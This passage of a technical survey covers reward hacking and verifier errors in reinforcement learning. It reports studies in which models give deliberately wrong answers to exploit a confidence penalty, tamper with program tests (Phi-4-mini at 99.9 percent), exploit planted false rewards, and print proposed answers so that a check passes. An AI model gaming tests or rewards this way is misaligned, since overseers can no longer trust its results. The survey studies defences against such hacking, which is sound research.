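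The certainty reward can add up to more than the reward for success, even though its weight is 0.1 and the task's is 10, because the robot earns it on every step. The robot chooses among 20 actions. If it gives one a probability of 98.1 percent and each of the others 0.1 percent, its self-certainty is about 3.6, which adds 0.36 per step. With a discount of 0.99, 100 such steps add about 23, more than twice the reward for success. Yong and colleagues' robots did improve at their tasks, so the incentive to be certain didn't prevent learning at that weight, but it helps explain why a larger weight could be harmful.

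Combining correctness with confidence can also reward deliberate mistakes. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies models that state how likely their answer is to be right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the model loses twice the squared difference between its stated confidence and the result, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right does best to state 30 percent, and expects

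0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12.

If the model gives an answer it knows is wrong and states a confidence of 0, it gets 0, which is better than giving its best answer whenever that answer's chance of being right is below one half. If the penalty has the same weight as correctness or less, a deliberately wrong answer is never the better choice. The paper finds that this kind of hacking can arise on practical datasets and gives conditions that rule it out. The verifier makes no mistakes in this example, so the false incentive comes entirely from combining the correctness reward with the penalty.

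### Which errors a bonus reduces

A bonus can help when the task reward gives too little guidance. It led the wheeled robot to the door handle and helped in games with distant rewards. This is similar to correcting false negatives, since useful early steps that would have earned nothing now earn something. But a bonus doesn't reliably correct a verifier that rejects right answers. Punjwani and Goldblum's explorer, for instance, gets no bonus for a correct answer that the verifier has rejected.

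None of these experiments shows a bonus reducing false positives. They mostly used accurate task rewards, such as a simulator's door angle or a game's own score, so they tested whether agents found the reward, not whether they avoided false ones. *CDE* argues that its bonus penalizes overconfident errors, but a wrong answer that the verifier accepts still earns the full task reward. More exploration could make false positives more common, because an agent that tries more things is more likely to find a loophole. In Deng and colleagues' coding experiments, models began exploiting loopholes sooner when they made more attempts per problem.

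Methods that reduce false positives use different information or turn the bonus into a penalty. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) audits some of the answers to establish whether they are right, and uses the results to correct training. This reduced hacking and increased correctness in simple simulated problems. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts RND's error from the score when choosing the best of several answers, on the grounds that a reward model is less trustworthy on unfamiliar answers. It reports that this can reduce reward hacking. The same penalty during training would have discouraged the wheeled robot from touching the door handle.

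## Using one signal to check the other

A designer can use a second signal to decide which rewards the agent should learn from, instead of penalizing everything unfamiliar. The second signal can block a reward, reduce it or replace it. An agent's own values can filter rewards from outside, and an outside test can filter rewards that a model computes from its own votes.

### Checking a reward against the agent's present values

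*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a filter of the first kind, called MCVL. It works with agents that store their experiences (each a state, an action, the observed reward and the next state) and train on them repeatedly. Before storing a suspicious experience, the agent predicts how it would behave after learning from that experience and checks whether its current values favor that behavior.

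The agent starts with data that contain no false rewards. It uses them to train a reward model m, which predicts the reward for each action, and a function Q, which estimates the total reward still to come. Whenever an observed reward differs from m's prediction by more than a set amount, the agent goes through four steps:

1. It makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
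2. It runs both copies in a simulation.
3. It scores both runs with its present m and Q, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the experience if the copy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

The score of a run of n steps is

m(s₀, a₀) + γ m(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹ m(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ).

In one test, a simulated arm called Reacher has to touch a target, but it also earns a false reward of 50 if its tip stays in a certain small region for 15 steps. When the arm first earns the 50, the reward model had predicted a much lower reward, so the check begins. The copy that trains on the experience learns to hold its tip in that region. The current reward model, which has not been trained on the 50, gives that behavior a low score for missing the target, so the agent discards the experience.

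If both scores are within ε of the true returns, a wrong acceptance can do only limited harm:

true return with the experience ≥ its score − ε ≥ the other copy's score − ε ≥ true return without it − 2ε.

The assumption is hard to meet. With the settings for most of the small grid worlds (γ = 0.95 and n = 30), ε can be as large as 15.7 times the reward model's worst error plus 0.21 times Q's worst error. The reward model must therefore be accurate about the true reward even for behavior that exploits the false one. The limit also applies to each decision separately, so losses could build up over many decisions.

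### Seven tasks with planted false rewards

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots:

| Task | Goal | Source of the false reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Box Moving | Push a box upward | A tile at the bottom pays 5, but exploiting it repeatedly pushes the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach an exit without using a forbidden cell | The penalty disappears when no supervisor is present |
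| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Deliver diamonds, not rocks | A switch changes the reward for rocks from −1 to +10 |
| Reacher | Touch a target | Holding still in one region pays 50 |
| Ant | Walk forward | Hard impacts at speed overload a motion sensor |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | A speed sensor misreads when it gets too close to the ground |

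The ordinary learning algorithms exploited the false rewards. Agents with the check performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, with ten runs per task. They also did better than a policy that stopped learning after the starting data, most clearly on the robot tasks.

The check's own contribution is less clear. In another comparison, Opryshko and colleagues removed it, froze the reward model after the starting data, and trained the agent on the frozen model's predictions instead of the observed reward. This method matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. It also failed in Tomato Watering, but there the agent with the check had the advantage of a simulation that tracked the real tomatoes and ignored the bucket's effect. The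 check did not work without this simulation, which was itself outside evidence.

However, a frozen reward model can't learn about a real reward missing from its starting data. In a version of Box Moving where collecting the extra reward of 5 did not interfere with pushing the box upward, the agent with the check accepted every experience and learned the best policy. In the original task, rejecting every unexpected reward did worse than the full check because it also threw away useful information. Surprise-based sensor rejection can lose useful information in the same way.

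The safe start is essential, because without any starting data the agent exploited the false reward just as the ordinary algorithm did. In Box Moving, 100 training steps in a version without the false reward protected some runs, and 300 protected all ten. The robots could start from random movements, which almost never triggered the false rewards. But if the starting data include a false reward, the reward model learns to predict it, and behavior that exploits it may pass the check. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of the boat race, where the agent would learn early that hitting targets earns reward.

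Each check takes a lot of computation, requiring 10,000 training updates and 1,200 simulated steps with the usual grid-world settings. Only unexpected rewards trigger a check, which limited the increase in total training time to a factor of 1.8 for Reacher, 3.0 for Ant and 4.2 for HalfCheetah. Nearly all the tests also used the real environment as the simulation. Opryshko and colleagues tried a learned simulation only in Box Moving, where it worked.

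### Reducing a reward instead of rejecting it

A language model's internal activity can also help correct an outside reward. Wu and Tang found a pattern in their models' activity that tracked tampering with program tests. Gupta and Joshi report that Wu and Tang then reduced the advantage of answers in which this pattern was strong during training. Phi-4-mini's tampering rate fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent, and the share of problems it solved rose from 1.2 to 12.0 percent, still below the 15.2 percent it reached when trained without access to the tests. Suppressing the pattern only while the trained model wrote its answers left the tampering rate at 72.3 percent. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, and this experiment covered one type of tampering.

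With several reward models, a designer can instead subtract a penalty for disagreement, for example

reward = average score − standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose three models score an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.36, so subtracting the second from the first gives a reward of 0.24. An answer that all three models score 0.6 keeps a reward of 0.6, because there is no disagreement to penalize. Like any measure of disagreement, this penalty misses errors that the models share.

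### A proof for the majority answer

Outside checks can make up for the lack of reference answers in majority-vote training, which usually collapses if it runs long enough. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, and the most common one becomes the candidate. Other software translates the problem and the candidate into Lean and searches for a proof. If it finds one, the answers that match the candidate earn 1 and the others earn 0. Checking only the candidate avoids having to search for a proof of every different answer.

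The Lean kernel is very reliable, but the translation into Lean is less so. On the training problems, 88.0 percent of correct answers passed the Lean check, and 84.5 percent of the answers that passed were correct. A language model judge accepted 96.1 percent of correct answers, but only 75.9 percent of the answers it accepted were correct.

A failed proof search doesn't show that the candidate is wrong, because the translation or the search may have failed. Giving all eight answers 0 would avoid rewarding a mistake, but GRPO would then learn nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues instead give the candidate a small penalty and reward the other answers according to how common they are among themselves. If α is the candidate's share of the votes, the rewards are

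- candidate: −0.01α + 0.01α²
- any other answer: α(z − z̄) + 0.01α²

where z is the share of the remaining non-candidate answers that agree with this one, and z̄ is the average of z over all the non-candidates.

Suppose six answers are 12 and two are 15, and the search finds no proof for 12. Then α = 0.75, and both z and z̄ are 1. Each answer of 12 gets a reward of about −0.0019, and each answer of 15 gets about 0.0056. GRPO divides these small rewards by their standard deviation, so the advantages become −0.58 and +1.73. The advantages would be the same if 15 matched an answer key, although the only evidence for 15 is that the search found no proof for 12.

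The method nevertheless did well. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge:

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof; if none, majority vote | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof; if none, no reward | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
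| Proof; if none, reward other answers | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

By Chen and colleagues' formula, the reward in the third row is identical to the ordinary majority vote in the row above, because the candidate earns 1 with or without a proof. Yet the scores differ by 4.4, 0.4 and 7.3 points. Chen and colleagues take the third row's low scores as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse, but if the rewards are identical, either training runs vary a great deal by chance or the two setups differed in some other way. The proof method's advantage over majority voting is only 0.9 to 2.8 points, so these unexplained differences make it less certain than it looks.

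The match with the answer key also hides differences between benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B scored 18.3 percent with the key and 13.8 percent with proofs. On a general knowledge test, it scored 45.1 percent with the key and 50.0 percent with proofs.

### Choosing which answers to look up

A designer who can afford correct answers for only some problems has to choose which ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure how much a correct label would change training on a problem. They calculate the advantages of its eight answers twice, once with the correct label and once with the majority vote, and take the distance between the two lists:

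gap = √[Σ (A_i − Ã_i)²],

where A_i is answer i's advantage with the correct label and Ã_i its advantage with the vote. Here are three cases in which five of the eight answers agree:

| The eight answers | Gap |
| --- | --- |
| The five are right | 0 |
| The five are wrong, and two others are right | 5.28 |
| All eight are wrong | 2.83 |

A label is most useful in the second case, because training then reinforces the right answer instead of the wrong one. In the third case, the label only stops training from reinforcing the mistake.

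Calculating the gap requires the correct label, so Wang and colleagues trained two small networks to predict it from the model's internal activity, the lengths of its answers and how the votes split. The first network selects the problems whose votes are most likely to be right, and the model trains on those votes. The second network estimates the gap for the remaining problems. The method gets labels for those with the largest estimates, up to 20 percent of all problems, and drops the rest. When the model trains on the votes for 25 percent of problems, 55 percent are dropped.

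These are the average scores on six sets of mathematics problems:

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, majority vote only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 | 26.32 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 | 26.23 |
| 20%, largest true gaps | 22.76 | 34.95 | 39.51 | 27.60 |
| 20%, predicted gaps, unreliable votes dropped | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 | 30.07 |
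| All | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 | 30.06 |

Buying labels at random was about as good as buying none, and training still collapsed. Training stayed stable with the full method, which both chooses the labels and discards most of the votes. The full method also beat selection based on true gaps, so better selection alone can't explain its success. Wang and colleagues found that the other selection methods, including random choice, improved when the model trained only on the bought labels and ignored the votes. Much of the harm therefore came from the remaining unchecked votes.

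On logic puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 21.0 percent with the full method, 20.9 percent with all labels, and 3.6 percent with majority voting. Wang and colleagues had set the share of trusted votes to zero for that model and task, so all the rewards came from outside. The self-generated signals still helped choose which labels to obtain.

### Weak evidence as extra votes

A check can be useful even if most of the answers it approves are wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model to translate each solution into a Python program. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, the solution passes the check and counts as five votes. Otherwise it counts as one. The answer with the most votes earns the reward, as in ordinary majority voting.

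Only 25 to 39 percent of the passing solutions from three models were correct. A check this imprecise can still help. Suppose 30 of 200 solutions are right, and the check passes 15 of them along with 37 of the 170 wrong ones. Only 29 percent of the passing solutions are right, but right solutions pass 50 percent of the time and wrong ones 22 percent, so passing is still evidence that a solution is right. The wrong solutions are also likely to be scattered over many answers, while the right ones all add votes to the same answer.

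The method beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics benchmarks, and each model gained 1.5 to 2.9 points on average. The largest gain was from 15.8 to 20.8 percent on the 30 AIME problems from 2024, or about one and a half problems. The check changed the winning answer on only 5 to 13 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. On simple logic puzzles, where a logic solver replaced Python, majority voting lowered accuracy from 52.1 to 48.6 percent, while the weighted vote raised it to 78.5 percent.

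When the model in training wrote its own checking programs, it still scored 0.9 to 3.6 points higher on AIME than with ordinary voting, because Python supplied results that did not depend on the model's confidence. But the check stopped helping when a model with only half a billion parameters wrote the programs. That model sometimes wrote a command that just printed the proposed answer, so the output matched whether or not the answer was correct. Average accuracy was then 14.3 percent, compared with 15.7 percent for ordinary voting.

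### Why the same check can help as a weight and hurt as a veto

Liao and colleagues also tried a hard filter, which ignores every solution that fails the check. It was less reliable than the extra votes and sometimes worse than no check at all. Two invented cases with 64 solutions show the difference:

| Solutions | Extra votes | Hard filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 right, none pass; 10 share a wrong answer, one passes | Right answer wins, 30 to 14 | Wrong answer wins, 1 to 0 |
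| 4 right, all pass; 40 share a wrong answer, none pass | Wrong answer wins, 40 to 20 | Right answer wins, 4 to 0 |

The first case could happen if the small model can't translate the method that most of the right solutions use. The filter then discards strong evidence because the check is unreliable. In the second case, the check is right, but five votes per solution are too few to overturn a wrong answer that the model gives consistently. Weighting is therefore safer than filtering when the check is poor, but it corrects fewer of these consistent mistakes.

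How much a failed check should count depends on how often right and wrong answers fail it:

odds after failing = odds before × (share of right answers that fail / share of wrong answers that fail).

Suppose the majority answer has a 75 percent chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 1. In the example with 200 solutions, 50 percent of right solutions and 78 percent of wrong ones fail, so a failure lowers the odds to 3 × 0.50/0.78 ≈ 1.9, or a 66 percent chance. Withholding the reward would usually be a mistake. Now suppose a proof search fails for 12 percent of right answers, as in Chen and colleagues' measurement, and for 80 percent of wrong ones. A failure then lowers the odds to 3 × 0.12/0.80 = 0.45, or a 31 percent chance, so withholding the reward is reasonable.

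A veto adds false negatives, so when a checker mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, it makes more sense to use the second signal to overturn rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, in which a small model reviews only the answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. TinyV improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step about 6 percent slower, but its developers did not report how many wrong answers it let through.

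### A trusted check every few steps

Another way to save money is to use an expensive, accurate checker on only some training steps. Egashira and colleagues tested this with their arithmetic problems, alternating a faulty checker with an error-free one. When the faulty checker alone led to a plateau, using the error-free one every 10 steps was mostly enough to turn the plateau into a delay. When the faulty checker alone led to a collapse, the same schedule only slowed it, and preventing it took an error-free check every 2 steps. In a run of 500 steps with 64 problems each, the error-free checker would check 3,200 problems if used every 10 steps and 16,000 if used every 2.

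The trained models usually kept producing the phrase that the faulty checker rewarded. They learned to combine it with correct calculation, so the faulty checker gave every answer a score of 1 and the models effectively trained only on the accurate steps.

GRPO's reliance on reward differences within a group of answers may explain why a collapse requires more frequent checks. If the faulty checker has already trained the model to write code it can't run, nearly all its answers are wrong, so the accurate checker gives whole groups 0 and those groups provide no learning signal. The accurate checker has to be used while the model still produces some correct answers.

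### How little outside evidence is enough?

The methods differ in what they cost and in the errors they have faced:

| Check | Effect on the reward | Cost | Tested on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's present values | Vetoes one experience | 1.8 to 4.2 times the training time on three robots | Planted false rewards missing from the starting data |
| Pattern in internal activity | Reduces the advantage | Access to the model's activity | Tampering with program tests |
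| Lean proof | Vetoes the majority answer | One proof search per problem | Wrong majorities in mathematics |
| Bought labels | Replace the vote | Labels for 20% of problems | Wrong majorities in mathematics and logic |
| Python or logic solver | Adds votes | One check per solution | Wrong majorities in mathematics and logic |
| Trusted checker on some steps | Replaces the faulty checker | 10 to 50% of steps | Planted false positives in arithmetic |

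The re-rendered robot reward belongs to none of these types, because it changes the evidence before the reward model scores it.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that a small amount of outside verification recovers most of what self-generated rewards lose compared with an answer key. They base this on the studies of proofs, bought labels and extra votes, but only the study of bought labels used a small amount of verification. Chen and colleagues attempted a proof for every problem, and Liao and colleagues checked every solution, up to 64 per problem. With 64 solutions, Liao and colleagues' method used 61 percent more tokens than ordinary voting. With 16, it used 60 percent fewer tokens than ordinary voting with 64 and scored higher on AIME, at 20.0 percent against 15.8.

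Using 20 percent of the labels closed about 55 percent of the gap between training with voting and training with all the labels for Qwen3-4B, 71 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, 88 percent for Qwen3-8B and all of it for Phi-4-mini. Liao and colleagues didn't train a model with an answer key, so their results can't show how much of this gap the extra votes closed.

No fixed percentage of checks is enough in general. Rentschler and Roberts largely prevented a collapse by showing their evaluator the correct answer to 1 percent of problems, while Wang and colleagues' random labels for 20 percent did not. Egashira and colleagues needed accurate checks on half of all steps in their worst case. The amount needed depends on whether the checks cover the harmful errors, how much weight they carry against those errors and what the model learns from the unchecked rewards.

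The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. The largest model in the three studies had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. Every training task had a short answer that a program could check against an answer key. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Only seven tested a defense against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on a single task or with a few models.
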